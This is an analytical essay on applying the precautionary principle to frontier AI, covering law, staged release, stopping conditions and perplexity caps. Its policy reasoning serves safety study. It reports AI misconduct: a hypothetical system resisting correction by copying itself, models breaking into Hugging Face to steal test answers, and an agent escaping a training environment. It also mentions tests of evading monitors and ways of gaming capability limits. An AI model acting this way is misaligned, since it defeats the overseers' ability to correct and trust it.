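The first premise is only that AI *could* do such harm, so it is the easiest to defend. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe the worst case. Someone gives a very capable AI system a goal that leaves out something people care about. The system works out that it can better achieve this goal if it stays switched on, keeps the goal unchanged and acquires more computing power. So it resists correction, perhaps by copying itself onto other computers, and people never regain control. None of this requires malice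 or consciousness. Climate change is slow enough to allow some trial and error, but Druzin and colleagues think people might get only one chance with a system like this.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 fits the start of that story, since OpenAI's models did something their developers never wanted in order to score well on a test. But stealing test answers falls far short of escaping human control for good. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026) rejects the idea of rogue AI altogether but accepts that AI systems pose risks.

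The premise holds despite that dissent, because AI could also cause irreversible harm in more ordinary ways. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them or a thief has copied them, so if the model can help people make biological weapons, that help remains available. Druzin and colleagues say the barriers to building dangerous AI are falling because anyone with enough computing power can run it. This understates the difficulty of training a frontier model, but it is about right for running a copy of one.

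The premise does not apply to much of what AI companies do. A hospital can correct a badly written letter and, with some trouble, replace a model that its supplier has retired.

### Unsettled science

Scientists agree that some activities carry a risk, though in some cases they can't say how likely it is. Druzin and colleagues think extinction by AI is more uncertain than any of these risks, because scientists disagree about whether the threat exists at all.

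They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, but that figure comes from a different survey. The first survey polled researchers who work on language, and they only had to agree that such a catastrophe was plausible. The second polled machine learning researchers. Nearly half of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Both surveys measured opinion and were taken before the launch of ChatGPT.

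Much of the worry about losing control of AI depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The evidence on this is mixed. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers had "unambiguously" rejected research papers produced by frontier AI agents. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. Both claims could be right, since AI might double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments without being able to produce a decent paper on its own.

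Disagreement alone can't justify precaution, because anyone could then justify it just by disagreeing. The European Commission asked for reasonable grounds for concern, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has asked for "plausible indications of potential risks". AI clearly meets that standard for cyberattacks, because an AI cyberattack has already happened. It probably meets the standard for biological weapons too, since Anthropic can no longer show that its models pose little risk. The grounds for fearing extinction are weaker, consisting mostly of expert opinion and arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. Reasonable people can disagree about whether those grounds are enough.

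### Measures at a proportionate cost

The third premise is the most doubtful, because the same lack of knowledge that supports the second premise weakens the third. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that a group of scientists meeting in Venice in 2024 warned that "we have not yet developed the necessary science to control" very advanced AI. If they were right, the only reliable safeguard a regulator could require for the most advanced systems may be not building them yet.

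The premise looks more plausible for existing models. OpenAI's new monitoring makes its most capable training runs more expensive but costs far less than stopping them. It is harder to judge how well such measures work, because the developers supply most of the evidence.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar. Druzin and colleagues doubt that this would work on a system clever enough to anticipate it. Dependence on AI is a more immediate problem. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. This is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma, because precautions tend to become harder to take the longer people wait. A power company can fairly easily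 switch off an AI system that balances its grid while its engineers still remember how to do the job, but not after most of them have retired.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion only rules out one excuse for delay. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues criticise, thinks regulators should wait until they know more. That can be sensible when information is coming soon, since a regulator who expects trial results next month may not need to ban anything now. But regulators often won't get information about AI unless somebody requires the tests that produce it. The argument is therefore a good one for testing, monitoring and better security, which are affordable and would reduce the uncertainty. It doesn't settle whether anyone should pause development, because people disagree about both the cost of a pause and whether it would work.

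### A duty under international law

Druzin and colleagues make the bolder claim that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They point out that treaties on the climate, fish stocks and dangerous chemicals all contain some form of the precautionary principle. They conclude that it has become a general principle of international law and that it also covers non-environmental threats to humanity.

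They then combine it with the right to life. This right forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and obliges them to protect people from other dangers. The European Court of Human Rights has applied that obligation to a rubbish tip and a reservoir close to people's homes. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and in a case against Australia it considered rises in sea level 10 to 15 years ahead. A state therefore needs laws on how dangerous activities are licensed, run and supervised. Human rights law places no direct duty on companies, so it would affect a private AI developer only through the state. This route is attractive partly because human rights courts and committees already exist and hear complaints.

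The claim about precaution is less secure than the claim about the right to life. A rule becomes customary international law when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires them to, and it then binds even states that signed no treaty. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether precaution is such a rule. Druzin and colleagues report most of the contrary evidence in their footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary rule. In 2011 the law of the sea tribunal saw only "a trend" towards making it customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who accepted the principle, argued in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment.

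In July 2025 the International Court of Justice strengthened the environmental part of the case with an advisory opinion on climate change. Foster's *Science and the Precautionary Principle* quotes the Court's view that states should not delay prevention "in the face of scientific uncertainty", and explains that the Court applied this to the customary duty to prevent environmental harm. But according to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the Court treated precaution as a guiding principle for interpretation. On that reading, precaution affects how carefully states must perform a duty they already have. States have no similarly established duty for AI, so Druzin and colleagues have to base one on the right to life. The Human Rights Committee expressly endorsed precaution in its guidance on that right, but it did so when discussing environmental damage and climate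 change.

Enforcement would also be difficult in the countries that matter most. China has signed but never ratified the treaty the Committee monitors, and the United States ratified it on terms that stop people from relying on it directly in American courts. Druzin and colleagues respond that the right to life is customary law and so binds every state. That may be true, but customary status doesn't give anyone a court in which to bring a complaint.

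If the duty exists, it probably requires care rather than a ban. The United Nations text of the climate opinion says diligence must be "more severe for the riskier activities", but it also says states need not end marine pollution immediately. A government could plausibly meet a similar duty by licensing and supervising AI developers.

International law gives a government firmer support when a trading partner challenges its precautions. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body held that a country may base its health policy on a minority scientific opinion, provided the source is qualified and respected. A government that restricted AI products because of a risk to life could make a similar argument without having to show that precaution is customary law.

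### The victims of delay

The case against precaution in AI predates ChatGPT. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2019), which warned that precaution would reduce economic growth, competitiveness and social progress. Castro and McLaughlin preferred an "innovation principle", which holds that the vast majority of innovations are beneficial and carry little risk, so governments should encourage them and deal with specific problems if they occur. They also wanted governments to hold AI to the same performance standards as people.

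Evidence from driverless cars supports that last idea. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people resist these cars although they are safer than human drivers. According to Fortune, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million miles of its own journeys and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. A city that keeps such cars out until they are perfect accepts more injuries in the meantime.

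But the innovation principle is a poor answer to worries about rare disasters. The fact that most flights land safely is no argument against inspecting aircraft. Like More's proactionary principle, the innovation principle also works only where people can repair the damage.

Some delays do little harm. Ten days after Castro and McLaughlin published their report, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 and held back the full version because people might misuse it. It released larger versions in stages, said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and published the full model that November. Some researchers had called the nine-month delay a publicity stunt, and in hindsight it was probably unnecessary, but it is hard to name anyone it seriously harmed.

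Precaution about AI is hardest to justify in medicine. If AI would help to cure a cancer in 2030 and a pause delays the cure to 2031, some people will die in between whom the cure could have saved. Gardiner's version of the principle applies only when people care little about the gains they are giving up, so it does not apply to patients who would be giving up a cure they need to survive.

However, a year's pause in building more powerful models might delay a cure by much less than a year. Kapoor and colleagues point out that clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so finding candidate drugs faster may not bring cures much sooner. They would look for ways to speed up trials. A pause could also leave medical researchers free to use existing models.

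Supporters of a pause can also compare how many lives it would save and lose. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year's pause would lead to 100,000 deaths by delaying cures. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. This threshold is so low that the same reasoning would justify almost any precaution that somebody could connect to extinction. The comparison also depends on a pause reducing the risk. Someone who thinks a pause would let a reckless rival take the lead would expect the risk to stay the same or rise.

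### Too vague to guide policy

In 2017 the European Parliament called for safety evaluations of AI and robots "in compliance with the precautionary principle". An official carrying this out could have defended anything from a questionnaire to a ban. Druzin and colleagues concede that the principle's exact meaning is unclear, and leave the form of regulation to later work. A critic could fairly question how useful the principle is to a government that has already decided to act and needs to choose a measure.

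The precautionary principle is most useful for comparing options that differ in how easily people can undo them. Suppose a developer can't tell whether its new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. It could publish the weights, or it could keep the model on its own servers for the first six months and screen what people ask. If the fear proves justified, the developer can withdraw the hosted model within hours, but it can never withdraw published weights. The principle therefore favours hosting the model first, even though nobody knows the probability of harm. The main drawback is that researchers and businesses wait six months for their own copies.

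The principle helps much less in deciding whether to train the model at all. Training it might create a danger, but not training it might leave people without a better defence against natural epidemics, so neither choice is obviously the cautious one. The complaint about vagueness is largely right here, and someone has to estimate the harms of each choice, however roughly.

### If rivals carry on

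Karnofsky defended Anthropic's change of policy partly by arguing that a lone pause would help developers who are less careful. Druzin and colleagues describe the same problem among companies and countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers would be better off if both slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. It can take the lead if its rival slows down and has to keep up if its rival races, so both race.

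Some restraint is still worthwhile. A developer that is six months ahead can spend two months on safety and still be ahead. Many precautions also work whatever rivals do. If Anthropic protects its weights from thieves, those weights are safer even if every other company leaves its own unguarded, so Anthropic has no reason to wait for the others. Pausing development depends more on what rivals do, and one company pausing alone may reduce the overall risk very little.

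The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong model. If a runaway AI would harm its maker and everyone else, a developer gains little by winning recklessly. Each developer would prefer to slow down as long as its rival did too, and would race only for fear of being left behind. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by cheating even when it knows its rival has slowed down, so an agreement needs penalties. In an assurance game, it may be enough for each side to see what the other is doing.

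During 2026 the leaders of three frontier developers spoke as if they were in an assurance game. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Amodei, who announced Anthropic's partial pause the same day, has said the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

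A precaution can be genuine even if it depends on other people. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in September 1987, while scientists were still establishing what had caused the hole over Antarctica. It would take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. That condition was precise and achievable, and countries met it in time for the treaty to start in January 1989. The United States and a few other countries had also banned most spray cans containing these chemicals in the late 1970s, without waiting for a treaty.

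The companies' conditions are much looser. If a pause needs every company and every country, a single refusal means none of the others has to pause, and there is no deadline for agreeing. Anthropic's condition depends on its own leaders' judgement. OpenAI's proposal is more concrete because it includes a suggested measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. But on 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable, although he offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

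A developer that says it would stop if others did can show that it means this by helping to get the others to stop. It could support laws that bind its rivals as well as itself, let outsiders check its largest training runs, or name the companies whose agreement would be enough. Hassabis's statement looks weaker by this test because the AI Safety Index described Google as largely uncooperative on policy. Until a developer does something like this, its conditional support for a pause is only a stated intention and doesn't protect the public.

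Governments can also act without waiting for the companies to agree. The Elders, a group of former political leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, reject the claim that governments shouldn't regulate AI because "geopolitical competition matters more than public safety". The group is right that governments still have a duty to protect their citizens when they compete with other countries. But a rule in one country can still push development to another, so competition is a stronger argument against a national ban on training AI than against rules for how hospitals or power companies use it.

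### Proportionate caution or resilience

On 16 November 2026 two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and the other on ethics, proposed what amounts to a moderate precautionary approach. Their joint statement appears in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The groups would let lower-risk applications move faster and require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They call safety and security "absolute prerequisites", and they want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without depending on the companies that make them.

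The best part of the precautionary approach is that it treats irreversibility as a separate reason for caution. A trial in one clinic and a change to a whole country's benefits system might have the same error rate, but the clinic can go back to its old method much sooner. The approach is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because the same model might write a birthday poem and help run a water plant. Regulators would have to be strict about its use in the water plant without knowing everything the model can do.

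Human oversight can become a formality in civilian work as well as in war. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) describes a hypothetical housing office clerk who may change any applicant's place in an AI system's ranking, but has only forty minutes to review two hundred names, or twelve seconds each.

Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think a society can't rely on keeping such models from dangerous people or on making every model behave well. They want many kinds of defence and say that resilience, the most neglected kind, should become central. Resilience means a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. A hospital that can still treat patients when its computers are down is resilient against cyberattacks, whether or not AI helped the attacker.

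They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a related argument in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They warned that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI turned out to be more like electricity or the internet. Restricting AI to a few approved companies, for example, would give those companies more power and make society depend on them not to make mistakes. This is Sunstein's point that precautions carry risks too, and it matters more when outsiders can check so little of what those companies do.

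Resilience also has a difficulty, which comes from one of its supporters' main claims. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. But hospitals, power companies and governments also have to adapt to become resilient, and an attacker can use a stolen model without waiting for an organisation's approval. Pendleton and colleagues' warning about infrastructure suggests that organisations can adopt AI faster than they learn to protect themselves from it. If so, slowing some deployments would give them time to become resilient.

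The European advisers would put more of the work of dealing with risk on whoever wants to deploy a risky system, while resilience leaves much of it to the people the system might harm. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer resilience, though some of them may help to pay for it. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience". In October 2025, the foundation announced a commitment of that size that was also to cover health research.

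Resilience often works better than precaution when harm is reversible, because it protects people from dangers that nobody predicted and from developers who ignore the rules. But it can't replace precaution against irreversible harm. Some measures serve as both precaution and resilience. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, which makes an attack harder whether the customer's instructions came from a frontier model, a stolen copy or a textbook. A government could require those checks now without first deciding whose forecast about AI is right.

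## What the principle would require of organisations that control powerful AI

A government can order DNA companies to screen their customers, but most precautions against frontier AI have to be taken inside the companies that build it. Nobody knows exactly how dangerous the technology is, and outsiders who rely on these companies also don't know how they will behave once caution becomes expensive.

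These uncertainties are connected. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He objects to picturing AI development as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He is probably right, which makes the choice of developer matter more, because a careless one could make a manageable technology dangerous.

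### How sure to be before relying on a company

Suppose that relying on Calder is worth *B* to the hospital if Calder behaves well, and costs it *L* if Calder doesn't. If *p* is the probability of good conduct, the hospital can expect to gain *p* × *B* and to lose (1 − *p*) × *L*. Relying on Calder makes sense only if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, which is true when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

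If the possible loss equals the benefit, the hospital needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of Calder. If the loss is nine times the benefit, it needs to be more than 90 per cent sure, and if the loss is 99 times the benefit, more than 99 per cent.

A good record rarely justifies that much confidence. In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, a company that had kept five easy promises and one hard one had an 87 per cent chance of being committed. But even a committed company kept only 80 per cent of its hard promises, so this company would have about a 72 per cent chance of keeping its next one. That is enough only if the loss is less than about 2.6 times the benefit. An observer would have to see a company keep about 300 hard promises in a row to show, from its record alone, that it keeps at least 99 per cent of them, for the same reason that a trial of 300 healthy beehives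 rules out only a rate of harm above 1 per cent. No frontier developer has faced close to that many hard promises.

When the possible loss is very large, reducing it may help more than looking for a more trustworthy company. Suppose again that the loss is 99 times the benefit. If the hospital could undo nine-tenths of the harm, the confidence it needs would fall from 99 per cent to about 91, and if it could undo 99 per cent of the harm, to about 50. A smaller trial doesn't in itself lower the required confidence, because using Calder in one clinic out of ten cuts the benefit and the loss by the same proportion, but it lets the hospital learn something before it risks more.

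Doubt about the danger also lowers the threshold. If Calder's misconduct would cause the large loss only one time in ten, the hospital can divide *L* by ten, which brings the threshold down to 91 per cent again. Companies make a version of this argument when they call the risks of AI speculative. The argument is fair if they have evidence that the probability is low. If nobody can estimate the probability, a company that picks a low figure is assuming that the danger is unlikely when it ought to show this.

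The formula also assumes that whoever gets the benefit bears the loss, but the hospital saves money on typing while its patients suffer most if their letters leak. Similarly, a frontier developer's shareholders gain from a release that could harm people who have never used its products. Even an honest developer will accept much less certainty than the public should want if it counts only its own losses. This is a good reason to make precautions a duty rather than leave them to each company's judgement.

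### Showing safety, and dangers that nobody can rule out

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a developer needs a better reason to release a model than the lack of proof that it is dangerous, and it has to test the model for plausible dangers. Under the strong version, it has to show that the model is safe. The usual way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades.

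Calder could write such a case for its letters. Calder might claim that a letter will almost never give a patient the wrong dose, because the model copies doses from the dictation, a separate program compares the two, and a doctor signs every letter. The evidence would be the error rate at each step, including how often tired doctors sign without reading. A critic would then know where to look for weaknesses. If doctors were signing every letter without reading it, the case would depend almost entirely on the comparison program.

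A safety case for a frontier model is harder to make because the model has so many uses. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable of something dangerous, or that it is capable but safeguards prevent it. The first argument is simpler but fails as models improve, and testers can only find out whether safeguards hold by attacking them repeatedly. There is also no agreed standard for how good a safety case has to be. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say that a promise to write "a viable safety case" is easier to game than a limit on something measurable. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that judges its own safety case will usually approve it.

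Developers often can't show whether a model is safe or dangerous. Precaution then requires them to treat the model as dangerous. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it switched on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model could give serious help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon. The protections included classifiers and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are very large files, these limits give the company more time to notice a theft.

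Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other tools on a user's behalf, as highly capable in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It set up a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model to check them for dangerous content.

The case for these safeguards depends on their cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that they cost £10 million a year in computing and lost customers, and that a biological attack would do £100 billion of damage. The safeguards are then worth having if they reduce the chance of an attack each year by more than one in 10,000. Even without proof that its model is dangerous, a company can reasonably believe that they would.

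Supporters of the strong version would be less impressed, because both companies released their models straight away instead of first showing that the safeguards worked. Releasing the models seems defensible here, since the companies could monitor the safeguards in use and tighten them. The decision was probably also easier because staff could admit doubt about these models without stopping the business. It may be best to respond to an unproven danger first with measures that disrupt the business little, and to take more drastic ones if the evidence gets worse.

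### Releasing models in stages

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. This was meant to let them find and fix flaws in important programs before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI did something comparable with Astra. On 1 September it said that the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. OpenAI was hoping to sell shares to the public soon, so it had a reason to want as many paying customers as possible. It also had a reason to look responsible to governments.

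Staged release satisfies the weak version quite well. A company can withdraw a hosted model from fifty organisations much more easily than from fifty million people, and it learns from those organisations before releasing the model more widely. But it can't withdraw what they learned from the model, so it has to choose them carefully. The choice also determines who gets protection first. A large software firm can fix its own products with Mythos, while a small hospital has to wait for the fix and then find somebody to install it. The hospital may not have long, since the signatories of an open letter that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described in August expected AI models to carry out more, and more complicated, cyberattacks within months.

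A more serious gap is that release is too late for the first precautions. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. By the time a developer releases a model, its staff and other AI systems have already worked with it for weeks or months.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, describes a proposal by Amodei that would help with this. After training a model that advances the frontier, developers would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research, so that testers could examine it before it helped build its successor. The public never sees this use of a model, and its effects could be hard to reverse. Developers would give up a lot by waiting, because a developer's best model is most valuable to its own researchers when no rival has anything as good. Under the strong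 version, a fixed wait would not be enough, and the developer would have to show that the model was safe to use internally before the wait could end.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

Publishing what a developer's models discover can also be irreversible. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods and have not named the affected algorithms.

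Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker, wait a few months for a fix, and then publish. That procedure doesn't work well here because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no single company can fix them. Everyone who uses the affected algorithms has to switch to the post-quantum standards, which cryptographers built on different mathematics to withstand quantum computers.

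Precaution favours withholding the methods at first. The companies can publish them later if that proves safe, but they can't take them back once attackers have read them. Their earlier conduct suggests they were weighing this and not just being secretive. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) set out two attacks its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other works against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them helped other researchers without exposing anyone.

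Withholding also has drawbacks. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Those officials haven't been entirely clear about the danger. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA's own notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. People in other countries also have to trust that the NSA, whose job includes intercepting foreign communications, will put defence first.

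The companies partly answered this objection by being open about the remedy. A hospital needs to know which encryption to adopt more than how the old kind fails. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so the public isn't relying on the companies alone. Both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They are unlikely to be doing this for show, although they also have a strong interest in protecting themselves.

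The companies were less open about their own conduct. They say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are not publishing exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't check this. Rivals might learn something from the dates about how fast the companies' models are improving, but an independent person could inspect the dates in confidence.

Under the strong version, a company would have to show that testing whether a model can break codes was safe before running the test, because it might produce a dangerous discovery. This is an odd requirement, since the weaknesses already existed and a rival or a hostile state might find them first. The companies point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Sunstein's objection is persuasive here. A better rule would allow the research but require the company to restrict access to the results and guard the model from the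 start.

### Holding less data

The cryptographic discovery is also a reason to keep less data. Someone may have copied a hospital's encrypted records years ago, hoping to read them later. Changing the encryption now protects new copies but not the old ones. Since nobody can promise that any encryption method will last for decades, the only records certain to be safe from future codebreakers are those that were never collected or were deleted before anyone could copy them.

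The weak version would require a company to state what it needs data for and to delete the data when it no longer needs them. The strong version would require the company to show the need before collecting any data. European law already goes some way towards the strong version. It limits personal data to what is necessary for the stated purpose and requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. In practice, a regulator often asks the organisation to do so only after somebody complains, as happened with the Royal Free.

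Training on a chat is harder to reverse than storing it, because a company can delete a chat from its servers but not easily from a model. A precautionary company would therefore leave training off until the user turned it on, which Anthropic did not do in its 2025 terms. Anthropic may have good reasons for keeping chats for five years when users agree to training, but under the strong version of the principle it would have to show that one year wasn't enough.

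Precautions against misuse favour keeping some records. A company that deletes every conversation after a day would have trouble noticing that a user had been planning an attack for weeks. After Tumbler Ridge, few people would want it to keep no records at all. A reasonable compromise might be to keep conversations that trained reviewers have flagged, delete the rest quickly, and stop anyone from using the flagged ones for training or product development. The flagged conversations would still contain people's worst thoughts, so the company would have to limit who could read them.

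### Deciding in advance when to stop

Doctors who run a large drug trial usually agree before it starts on which results would end it early. They do this because, after putting years of work into a trial, they may find reasons to continue it. An independent committee looks at the data as they arrive, while the doctors treating the patients often don't know who is getting the drug.

An AI developer has the same problem. A useful stopping condition would specify what to measure, the level at which work stops, who decides whether a model has reached that level, and what must happen before work restarts. Calder might agree to suspend its model if more than one letter in 10,000 contained a wrong dose. The hospital's chief pharmacist would check the count, and Calder could restart once a corrected version had passed a test on 50,000 letters.

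Frontier developers have stopped or delayed work, but they mostly decided to do so at the time rather than in advance. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic wanted time to secure its model weights better and improve alignment, meaning how well its models do what people intend. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models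 more capable to work such as alignment.

Anthropic's delay is the more precautionary of the two because no particular incident prompted it. Moving 100 people is also a sacrifice, and harder to reverse quietly than a statement. But the delay runs until January, whereas a stopping condition would make the company wait for a particular result, such as outside experts trying for a month to steal a copy of the weights and failing. If the experts succeeded, the company would have to wait longer, even if that meant losing its lead.

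The weak version doesn't require a company to bind itself like this. The company would only have to say what would make it stop, and explain its reasons when it carried on. Under the strong version, stopping would be the default, and the company would need a positive reason to think that training the next model was safe before it went ahead. Developers come nowhere near meeting that standard, and it would probably be excessive for training runs only slightly larger than the last.

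### A shared limit on capability

The most ambitious proposal for a stopping condition came on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman called for shared limits that developers could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes these as "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that good behaviour by an AI system is not enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

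Requiring safeguards before each threshold is a strong precautionary rule because it puts the burden of proof on the developer before it has a finished model it wants to sell. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that passed it. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That is harsh for a document OpenAI describes as a starting point, but it accurately describes the proposal's effect so far.

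The suggested measure is perplexity. A language model reads a text and, at each step, assigns probabilities to the word or piece of a word that might come next. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The quantity inside the outer brackets is called the loss, and it carries the same information. Lower values of either mean better predictions, so a limit would be a minimum that developers agreed not to go below.

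Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text, and that later stages mainly harness that intelligence. If so, loss measures something fundamental. It also has the practical advantage of being a single number. OpenAI published its losses even though this shows competitors more clearly where it stands, and Anthropic responded by publishing its own.

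In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is a useful research tool but thinks it is a poor limit by itself. For his best evidence, he compared the losses of models that OpenAI has already released with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one figure. Faisal reports the results.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
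|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well but differ greatly in ability, because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that such a limit could push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

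These figures weaken the case for a limit on loss alone. But Pachocki had suggested limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and had himself named advances outside pretraining as a problem. There is also some evidence that a limit on loss would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that models with published weights and the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't confident that it does, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

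Developers could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any test that contains one. The model would get the worst possible score and stay within any limit, though it could do nearly everything a normal model can. That trick would be obvious, but a company might choose training data that made its score slightly worse in ways that were harder to spot. Honest changes in method, such as training a model to predict several pieces of text at once, could also make the measure unclear.

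Larsen and colleagues also worry that capabilities could jump when a limit ends. Suppose researchers discover improvements worth five points a month on a capability index, but a limit stops them from using these in a new model for six months. The next model could then jump by 30 points, and the people responsible for safety would have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because the delay gives safety researchers more time and the limit could loosen gradually. But they want a reasonable third party to judge whether companies comply.

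Kaplan would replace the single number with three measures: a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to turn into a limit because three measures give a company more to argue about than one. The last also seems hard to estimate, since METR was almost evenly divided on whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed.

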